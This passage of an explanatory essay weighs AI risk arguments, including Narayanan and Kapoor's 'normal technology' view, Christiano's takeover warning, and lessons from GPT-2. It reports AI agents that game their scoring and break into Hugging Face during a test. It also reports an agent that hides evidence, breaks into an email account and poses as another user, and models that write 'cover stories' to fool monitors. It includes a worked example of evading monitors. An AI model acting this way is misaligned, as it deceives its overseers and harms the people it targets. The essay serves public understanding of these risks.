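The chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. If a better model makes up for some of the missing skill and raises the third step to 40%, the chance quadruples to one in 250. Better access alone could at most double the original chance, because half of such groups already have access. If a developer lets anyone download a model as capable as the original one, the first two steps both rise to nearly 100%, and the chance becomes about one in 100.

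Multiplying averages can give a badly wrong answer when the steps depend on each other. Suppose 10 of every 100 groups are well funded, with a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 90% chance of having the other means. For the rest, the chances are 10% and 1%. The averages across all groups are 18% and 9.9%, which multiply to 1.8%. But 8.2% of the groups manage both, because the well-funded groups are likely to succeed at each step. Dependence can also lower the risk, for example if a company cuts off access when it sees its safeguards failing.

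Nobody has good figures for most of these steps. Laboratory trials and counts of exploited software flaws give clues about some of them, but researchers know little about how attackers use AI in practice.

### The case for delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's effects will take decades to arrive. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people then have to change how they work. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, faster invention does little to speed up the later stages.

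Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from it only when their owners redesigned them around production lines. Generative AI seemed to spread faster. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. One tool for predicting sepsis used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

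On misuse, they argue that no amount of training will make a model refuse only the harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They would rely mainly on defences at the points where attacks arrive, such as email filters and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. These work whether or not the attacker used AI, and AI can improve them.

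Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extend the argument to AI that improves itself. They describe a "long causal chain" between new abilities and their effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more.

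### Which harms don't have to wait?

Slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. A company may need thousands of employees to change their habits before it benefits from AI, but a criminal needs only a model and a target. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their 2026 essay, writing that attackers don't have to wait for "the slow process of organizational adoption".

One success among many attempts can also be enough to cause harm. If 1,000 groups try independently and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This matters more for computer crime, which many people attempt for money, than for biological weapons, which few people want to use.

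Defenders may have little time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, are at most a few months behind the best private ones. They see this as a reason to invest in defences, because restricting the best models would delay attackers only briefly. But defences also take time to build. If a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable software and attackers get a capable model after six months, the hospital is exposed for the remaining six months.

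Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. However, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, a stage that was supposed to be safe. AI companies also use their newest models before any customer does, so a model that speeds up AI research can have large effects without leaving the company that built it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* argues more narrowly that gradual early effects don't show that AI will continue to resemble past technologies.

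The case that harm will lag behind capability is strongest for jobs and the economy, where large effects had not appeared by late 2026. It also has some force for biological weapons, because an attacker has to obtain materials and work with them. It is much weaker for cyberattacks and for what happens inside AI companies.

### Could training produce a model that resists control?

Paul Christiano argued in November 2026 that the gravest danger doesn't require a human attacker. Christiano helped invent a way to train models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.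 He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Christiano puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk for the next year looks more like 10% than 1%.

His argument starts with how developers train models. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described current training as rewarding models for scoring well rather than for really helping. Helping is usually the best way to score well, but sometimes cheating works better and the grader misses it. Training then reinforces the cheating, and more capable models are better at finding chances to cheat.

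Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses when this happens. Training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever doing so earns more on average than obeying it, even after penalties. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a task:

1. If it obeys the rules, it finishes 40% of the time and averages 0.4 points.
2. If it breaks them, it finishes 90% of the time, but a monitor catches it on 30% of attempts and deducts 2 points. It averages 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points, so training favours obedience.
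3. If the agent gets better at hiding and the monitor catches only 10% of attempts, breaking the rules averages 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. Training now favours breaking them.

Early examples were harmless. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) warned that a badly chosen reward can lead an agent to put collecting rewards above everything else. In a boat-racing game, an agent kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race.

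The examples from 2026 are more serious. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, discussed the case in an interview headlined "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" (Patel, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*).

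Christiano's own example comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in the way, it hid evidence of its actions. It also broke into a maintainer's email and created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to persuade the maintainers that its request was reasonable.

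These cases are good evidence that current training can produce cheating and deception, but weaker evidence that AI will take over. The agents were pursuing tasks people had set, and neither account describes an attempt to gain lasting power. A takeover would also require AI to become far more capable and people to fail to stop it in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developers' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk. They mean that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and better AI can help detect deception as well as carry it out. They also expected agents trained to pursue a single goal over long periods to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, which is harder to believe after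 the break-in at Hugging Face.

Good behaviour in tests offers limited reassurance. Christiano says that models can recognise a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's models are generally "pretty nice". Future systems could be far more numerous and capable than people, and might behave differently when nobody could correct them.

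Christiano expects better graders to help with the next few generations of models, but he told Patel that no current approach on its own has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described the same dangers in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano therefore didn't devise the argument to fit this year's incidents, but the argument's age isn't evidence for his dates.

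### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report, published on 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in some internal tests.

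Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, but some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve such problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, citing a recent delay in pretraining a model.

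The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The article also doesn't say what share of staff agree with them. But the sources know about models that outsiders can't test, so their concerns are a good reason to demand the test results.

### How have past alarms turned out?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released larger versions in stages, and in August two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

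GPT-2's release did not lead to the large amount of harmful text that people had feared. However, OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible, and delaying the full release by nine months had little downside. Much better models later made convincing fakes cheap to produce, so the company had identified a real kind of harm but worried about it too early.

One false alarm is weak evidence about whether the next warning will be false too. If one person warns of a 5% chance of harm and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, a single harmless release fits both views almost equally well, since its probability is 95% on the first and 99.9% on the second. Twenty independent harmless releases in a row would favour the sceptic, since the chance of that is 36% on the first view and 98% on the second. Even then, we would learn little from the record about a model with new abilities.

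Only some of the other alarms proved justified. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that many people had wrongly predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections. In their 2026 essay, they recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it. Encryption later made online banking possible. But fears about computer worms, programs that spread themselves across networks, were justified. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage before better software and faster repairs reduced the threat.

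Learning this way is acceptable only if society can recover from the first disaster. It could recover from computer worms, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover.

### Acting before the evidence is firm

Waiting for clear evidence makes sense if people can respond quickly once they have it. But if a slowdown took a year to arrange and the first unmistakable warning came six months before a disaster, a slowdown arranged in response to that warning would start six months after the disaster.

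Christiano thinks the world may already be in this position, because AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within months. Gibbs reports that Christiano wants developers to stop training larger, smarter models until they have a reliable way to slow down later. He is especially worried about theft. If a rival country stole the technology, the US might have to choose between continuing work it considered unsafe and stopping while the rival went on. He therefore thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms "right now," until they can protect their models and research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

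Acting early also has drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk can't justify drastic policies, because neither a record of similar events nor a precise model supports them. They also think governments shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model could then put everyone who relied on it at risk.

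A voluntary pause would avoid the objection about freedom, but it would face the competition problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. People also may not yet understand what is at stake, a further problem raised in the debate that Patel hosted.

Some measures would help whether Christiano or his critics are right. Narayanan and Kapoor support early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defenders. Choices are harder when a measure reduces one danger but increases another. For example, releasing open-weight models gives defenders better tools and weakens monopolies, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage such releases while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Changing course in time would require the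 ability to slow down quickly, which Christiano says is missing.
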